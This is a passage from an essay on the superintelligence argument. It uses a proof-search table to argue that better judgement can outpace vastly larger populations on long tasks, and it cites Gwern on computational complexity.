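To compare one mind with many, suppose a proof takes 40 steps, with ten possible moves at each step, and only one sequence of moves works. Nobody can tell that a sequence is wrong until the end. A mind with good judgement can rule out most of the moves immediately, and checking each remaining sequence takes one second. The table shows how long it takes to check them all.

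| Moves left at each step, on average | Sequences to check | One mind | Ten billion minds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 36,000 | 10 hours | About a second |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 35,000 years | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 390 billion years | 39 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^16 years | 3.8 million years |
| 10 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^32 years | 3 × 10^22 years |

A mind that narrows its choices to 1.3 moves at each step finishes within a day. A civilisation of ten billion people who narrow theirs to four moves takes 3.8 million years, which is probably longer than it will last. Having ten billion people instead of one helps only as much as dividing the number of moves at each step by about 1.8. In a proof of 400 steps, that figure falls to about 1.06. So the longer the task, the less a larger population can make up for weaker judgement.

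By the strict test, this is a very large amount of work but not a real threshold, because about 10^19 people could finish it in a day. Better organisation could also make the work manageable. If the people knew three intermediate results that split the proof into four stretches of ten steps, they would need to check only about 4.2 million sequences, which one person could do in seven weeks. But somebody would have to find those results, and that may take the judgement the civilisation lacks.

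The gap is also milder in one respect than the one between chimpanzees and novelists, because an ordinary mathematician can check the proof's 40 steps once the superior mind has written them down. A chimpanzee can't check a novel, so the closest human equivalent would be an achievement that people couldn't recognise even when they saw it.

For practical purposes, though, a task that takes millions of years is out of reach. The argument about superintelligence therefore doesn't need a real threshold, only the weaker premise that a machine might do some things in a useful time that no realistic number of humans could. The essayist Gwern makes a related point in disputing that computational complexity will keep AIs close to the human level. Gwern argues that AIs and humans could still differ greatly in which problems they can solve, and that even small differences on individual tasks can compound.

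This weaker argument is more plausible, but the comparison with chimpanzees gives it very little support. The argument depends on how much better a machine's judgement would be than ours, how many important tasks reward that judgement, and how quickly people could learn the machine's methods. The comparison can show that a gap in ability may be too wide for greater numbers to close in practice, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the gap between humans and a future machine.
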